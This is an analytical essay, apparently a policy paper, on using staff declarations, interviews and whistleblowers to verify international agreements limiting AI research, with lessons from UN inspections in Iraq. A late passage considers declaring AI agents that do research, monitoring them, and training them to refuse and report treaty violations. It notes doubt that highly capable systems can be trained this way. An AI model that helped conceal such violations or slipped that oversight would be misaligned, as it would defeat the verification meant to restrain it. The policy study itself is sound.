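Blix asked Iraq for everyone associated with "some aspect" of its programmes, and Iraq alone decided the doubtful cases. A request for "AI researchers" would create far more such cases. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also count about 70,000 people at the leading conferences, a million employees at the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

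The problem remains when the request concerns a single AI model. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom three companies had credited in their technical papers:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies did not define these groups in the same way and probably left out people such as data centre staff. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for the computing infrastructure but did not name the engineers. A government asked to list the people who built GPT-4 could therefore have defended a list of 85 names or one of 287.

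The agreement should specify the role, the period and the facility before anyone compiles a list. The list could cover, for example, everyone who in the past two years was able to start a training run or change the training code on any computing cluster above a stated size. Access records can show who meets that test, much as a payroll could have shown who worked at Muthanna. The managers who decide what to train may never log in, so the agreement would have to name their posts separately.

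A test based on access also lets a state name people without admitting wrongdoing. Iraq named the staff of missile projects it considered legal far more readily than the staff of its past programmes. If a treaty asked for the names of everyone doing banned research, states would return empty lists, because naming anyone would mean admitting a violation.

Such a test would miss people who work on small machines. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, needed less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Few consumers own that much, but inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so an inventor will often need access to a big cluster eventually. The inventor would then appear on the list if that cluster is declared.

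Each new list should also explain every name that has disappeared since the last. Iraq's December list left out people whom Iraq had named in earlier declarations, and nobody had required it to say why. A person might have died, changed jobs or roles, or been listed by mistake. If they have left, the explanation should name their next employer. Researchers often move between AI companies, so one departure means little, but inspectors would want to know if thirty people had left three laboratories for the same unknown firm. The IAEA worked this way when it traced Iraq's old centrifuge group.

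Inspectors also need names from sources that the declaring state does not control. Most of the chemical names in UN files came from papers that were not written for inspectors, such as Muthanna's telephone directory. AI laboratories leave similar traces in research papers, conference programmes, public code and the records of foreign suppliers. These traces could become scarce once companies know that inspectors use them. Scher and colleagues added up 2,708 contributors from the papers of six developers, but already found too little detail from Anthropic and xAI to include them.

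Inspectors should therefore keep some of their sources secret. If a laboratory knows that they check its list against published papers, it can list only the people named on those papers, and the check will find no omissions. To find the missing names, inspectors can show former employees the list for their old team and ask who is missing, provided that the agreement lets outsiders see that part of it.

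### Following up missing names

American officials treated Iraq's short list as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq supplied more names of chemical programme staff about a week after UNMOVIC pointed out the gap. A missing name should start an inquiry with a deadline. The inspectors would ask about the person, and the state would have perhaps 30 days to explain, with a supporting record, whether the person had left, fell outside the definition or was omitted by mistake. If the state gave no answer or a false one, the inspectors could ask for an interview and then for access to the workplace.

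The draft AI treaty has no such intermediate step. It allows surprise inspections of suspect sites, at most 20 a year in each country, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a stronger right to demand inspections, because the inspected state cannot refuse, but no state has ever used it. AMC Insights argues that states hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful patron. Inspectors could ask about a missing name without a vote or an accusation.

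Inspectors who asked about particular staff would reveal which names they had, and perhaps who had supplied them. As in Curveball's case, it would be safer to request the records of a whole team, or of everyone who had used a certain cluster in a certain month.

Interviews with AI researchers would need better terms than UNMOVIC could offer, since most of the Iraqis it invited would not meet its inspectors alone. Both Scher's paper and the draft treaty suggest that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This would again put a government minder in the interview, as Iraq did. An independent lawyer or an official from a third country could watch for misconduct without reporting to the researcher's government.

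Interviews would also be safer if they were routine. If inspectors talk to everyone on the list, or to a large random sample, a meeting with them attracts no suspicion. Harack and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which everyone in a designated group regularly travels to a neutral site and answers a single yes-or-no question about whether they know of a violation. The inspectors and the state would see only the total, so the state could not identify who had said yes. But some people will press the wrong button or misunderstand the rules. If one in a hundred makes such a mistake, a group of 400 will produce about four false alarms each time. Two or six reports would then mean little, but twenty would justify a search.

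Researchers would still have reason to be afraid. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, mostly American. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, so it isn't direct evidence about those who kept quiet. But most of them lived in a country with courts and a free press, and an engineer on a secret military project would have much less protection.

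Beri and Baker recommend anonymous channels, legal protection and rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of any fine. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, but they worry that cash rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum can also distort testimony, as Curveball showed.

### An example: 400 declared, 900 found

Suppose that a laboratory declares 400 staff under the access definition. From papers, code records and interviews, inspectors collect 900 names. Of the 400 people on the list, 350 also appear among the 900. The laboratory seems to have declared only 39 per cent of its people, and 550 names need an explanation. The inspectors ask about all of them, and a month later they have sorted them as follows:

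| Explanation | Names | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Left before the two-year period | 180 | Leaving dates and next employers |
| Employed there, but without access to training | 130 | Job descriptions and access records |
| Employed by a university, contractor or cloud company | 90 | Records of the other employer |
| Same person under another spelling or a username | 60 | Account and staff records |
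| Declared by another laboratory | 50 | The other laboratory's list |
| No explanation | 40 | – |

If the explanations hold up, the list should have had 440 people, and the 400 it names are 91 per cent of them. The inspectors can also estimate how many people neither side has named. Their own sources contain 390 people who belong on the list, and the laboratory declared 350 of them, so capture–recapture gives a total of 400 × 390 / 350, or about 446. About six people would then be missing from both the list and the inspectors' sources, as long as the laboratory did not build its list from the same papers.

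The result depends heavily on the definition. If the 90 outside workers could also start training runs, they belong on the list, and coverage falls to 75 per cent. The laboratory may have left them out in good faith because they are on someone else's payroll. The agreement should therefore specify which employer declares a contractor.

The remaining 40 omissions look innocent if the people are scattered across many teams, if most of them joined in the last few weeks, and if the laboratory adds them promptly when asked. The omissions look much more serious if they include a whole team. If the laboratory had left out 40 of the 440 people at random, the chance that a particular team of five would be missing entirely would be about one in 200,000. Even if all 440 people worked in teams of five, the chance that at least one of the 88 teams would be missing entirely would be about one in 2,300.

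A team may be missing by mistake, for example because the laboratory bought a small company and forgot to add its staff. The inspectors would check when the five stopped publishing, which clusters they used and whether they all moved at the same time. The case for concealment becomes strong if the laboratory denies knowing them but its own access records show them at work last month. Even that would prove only that the laboratory hid people. To prove that it had broken the limits on research, the inspectors would need evidence of what the five had been doing, such as code or the records of a training run.

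In this example, 510 of the 550 missing names have harmless explanations, yet a politician could truthfully announce that the laboratory had failed to declare 550 people. Blix's comparison of Iraq's list with the UN files could be used the same way. Inspectors should therefore publish the number of missing names only after sorting them by explanation, or publish the categories with the number.

### How AI work differs from Iraq's programmes

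Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council could give it orders. Nobody could impose a list on the United States or China, which would be checking each other. Each would know that it had to provide whatever it demanded of the other, which would probably lead to a shorter list and a narrower definition of who belongs on it. Reciprocity would also remove one of Iraq's grievances, that its enemies collected names and gave none in return.

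Iraq's officials were mostly trying to reconstruct work that had ended a decade earlier, and the government had destroyed many of the records. AI companies have current payrolls and access logs, so honest errors should be fewer and easier to correct. Inspectors could also be less tolerant of excuses, because a laboratory could not plausibly claim to have lost track of who could use its most expensive machines.

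Iraq's weapons staff worked mostly for the state, and a single directorate compiled the list, whereas governments would have to collect AI lists from many private firms. A firm might deceive its own government, so inspectors would need to find out which of the two had left a name out before they could blame the country. Firms also have commercial reasons to object, because rivals could use a list of the people who train their best models to hire them away. Privacy laws might limit what firms could hand over.

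The biggest difference from the Iraqi case is that AI systems are taking over part of the research. Scher writes that the leading companies are working to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, and that people are still important to the process but will probably become much less so within several years. By the time an agreement came into force, AI systems might do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it. A laboratory could then expand its research without hiring anyone. A chemical plant that doubled its output usually needed more operators, so Iraq's staff numbers gave some indication of the size of its programme. The number of researchers at an AI laboratory will become less and less useful for judging the scale of its research.

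Automation also reduces the number of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will remain, such as executives, data centre builders and those who supervise the AI systems. But it is easier to find ten loyal employees for a secret project than 500. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a cheat needs only computing power.

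A declaration could list AI agents as well as people. A laboratory would report which models it allows to write training code or start experiments, how much computing power they use and who supervises them. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of humans. Baker and colleagues also mention training AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who did so would then be witnesses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that current systems could probably learn to refuse such work after a few years of research, but that this may be extremely difficult with much more capable systems.

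### The danger to the people named

Iraq complained that foreign intelligence services would use the names inspectors collected. Iran's experience has made that fear harder to dismiss. In March 2007 the Security Council placed two Iranian nuclear scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, on a public sanctions list. Abbasi survived a bomb attack on his car in November 2010. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four other Iranian scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead near Tehran in November 2020. In June 2025 Israeli air strikes killed Abbasi and other scientists, at least 14 in all according to Israel's ambassador to France.

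In January 2012 Iran told the Security Council that it strongly suspected the killers had used the sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists. No public evidence shows that anyone leaked the agency's records, and the killers may not have needed them. The sanctions list was public, and Israel had its own sources, including a large part of Iran's nuclear archive, which its agents took from Tehran in 2018. But the agency could not prove that it had leaked nothing, and the suspicion gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to keep people away from inspectors.

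Many AI researchers put their names on papers and their employers on public profiles, so a list would reveal little about them. It would reveal much more about people who do not publish, and about who currently works on which project and where. Harack and colleagues warn that even where someone lives or works may be a matter of national security. If governments came to see AI as decisive in war, the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues call critical would be obvious targets for recruitment, blackmail or worse.

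The draft AI treaty makes it a violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity and directs inspectors to guard other secrets. Yet it also obliges the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Each country's intelligence services would thus receive whatever the body learned about the other's researchers. UNMOVIC, by contrast, accepted intelligence from governments and sent nothing back. A register of AI staff would need a similar barrier, even though governments would trust the results less if they had to rely on the inspectors' judgement.

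The simplest way to protect declared staff is to collect less information about them. Inspectors need a name, a role, a workplace and dates, but not a home address or a photograph. The state could also keep the full list on its own territory, under the inspectors' seal, and let them consult it there without taking copies.

Cryptography offers another option. *AI Verification* (Harack and colleagues, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. It applies cryptographic methods to computing, but a state could also use them for a staff list. The state would turn each name into a code with a mathematical function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and hand over only the codes. An inspector who found a name in a paper would put it through the same function and check whether the resulting code was on the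 list.

This simple version has a serious weakness, because names are easy to guess. A spy could run the name of everyone who has published an AI paper through the function and recover most of the list in minutes. To prevent this, a neutral body could hold a secret key that the function requires, answer one query at a time and limit the number of queries. Spelling would also be a problem, because changing one letter produces a completely different code. The register would have to use fixed identity numbers or agreed spellings, or it would worsen the trouble that UNSCOM probably had with Arabic names. Inspectors could also no longer read through the list and notice anything odd, such as a laboratory with no engineers.

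### The case against personnel lists

Harack and colleagues think that agreements should rely mainly on hardware. A state can show what a known team is doing, but can hardly show that no other team exists. It can also use its power over its citizens to keep a secret project away from everyone on the list, staff it with loyal people, and threaten them or their families. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a fact, and comparatively easy to account for all advanced AI hardware. Iraq supports them on the first point, since UNMOVIC's files were incomplete after seven years of inspections by its predecessor.

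Hardware is also easier to count for practical reasons. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, each chip can carry a serial number, and a large data centre uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Staff can resign, appear under different spellings of their names, or fear for their relatives. Inspectors with a limited budget and limited political support might do better to concentrate on chips. Scher adds that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A register of everyone with a rare and valuable skill would help a government that wanted to stop them from leaving the country, as Saddam Hussein tried to do.

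But the hardware approach also has gaps. Inspectors may miss small clusters, and the devices that would show what a chip is doing still need years of development. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone who tampers with such devices needs accomplices, such as chip designers and data centre technicians. Interviews might expose these accomplices and could start almost at once, but inspectors need some record of who does the work to choose whom to interview.

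Harack and colleagues accept that whistleblowing could work in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for armies or secret government projects. A staff list would probably have the same limits. It would work best at companies that already publish much of what they do, and Iraq's experience suggests that a determined government would leave its most secret staff off the list. Even so, a secret team might need those companies' machines. Scher expects that violators with only small hidden clusters would be tempted to run their largest training jobs on declared machines, and inspectors could use a list of the people with access to those machines to decide whom to question.
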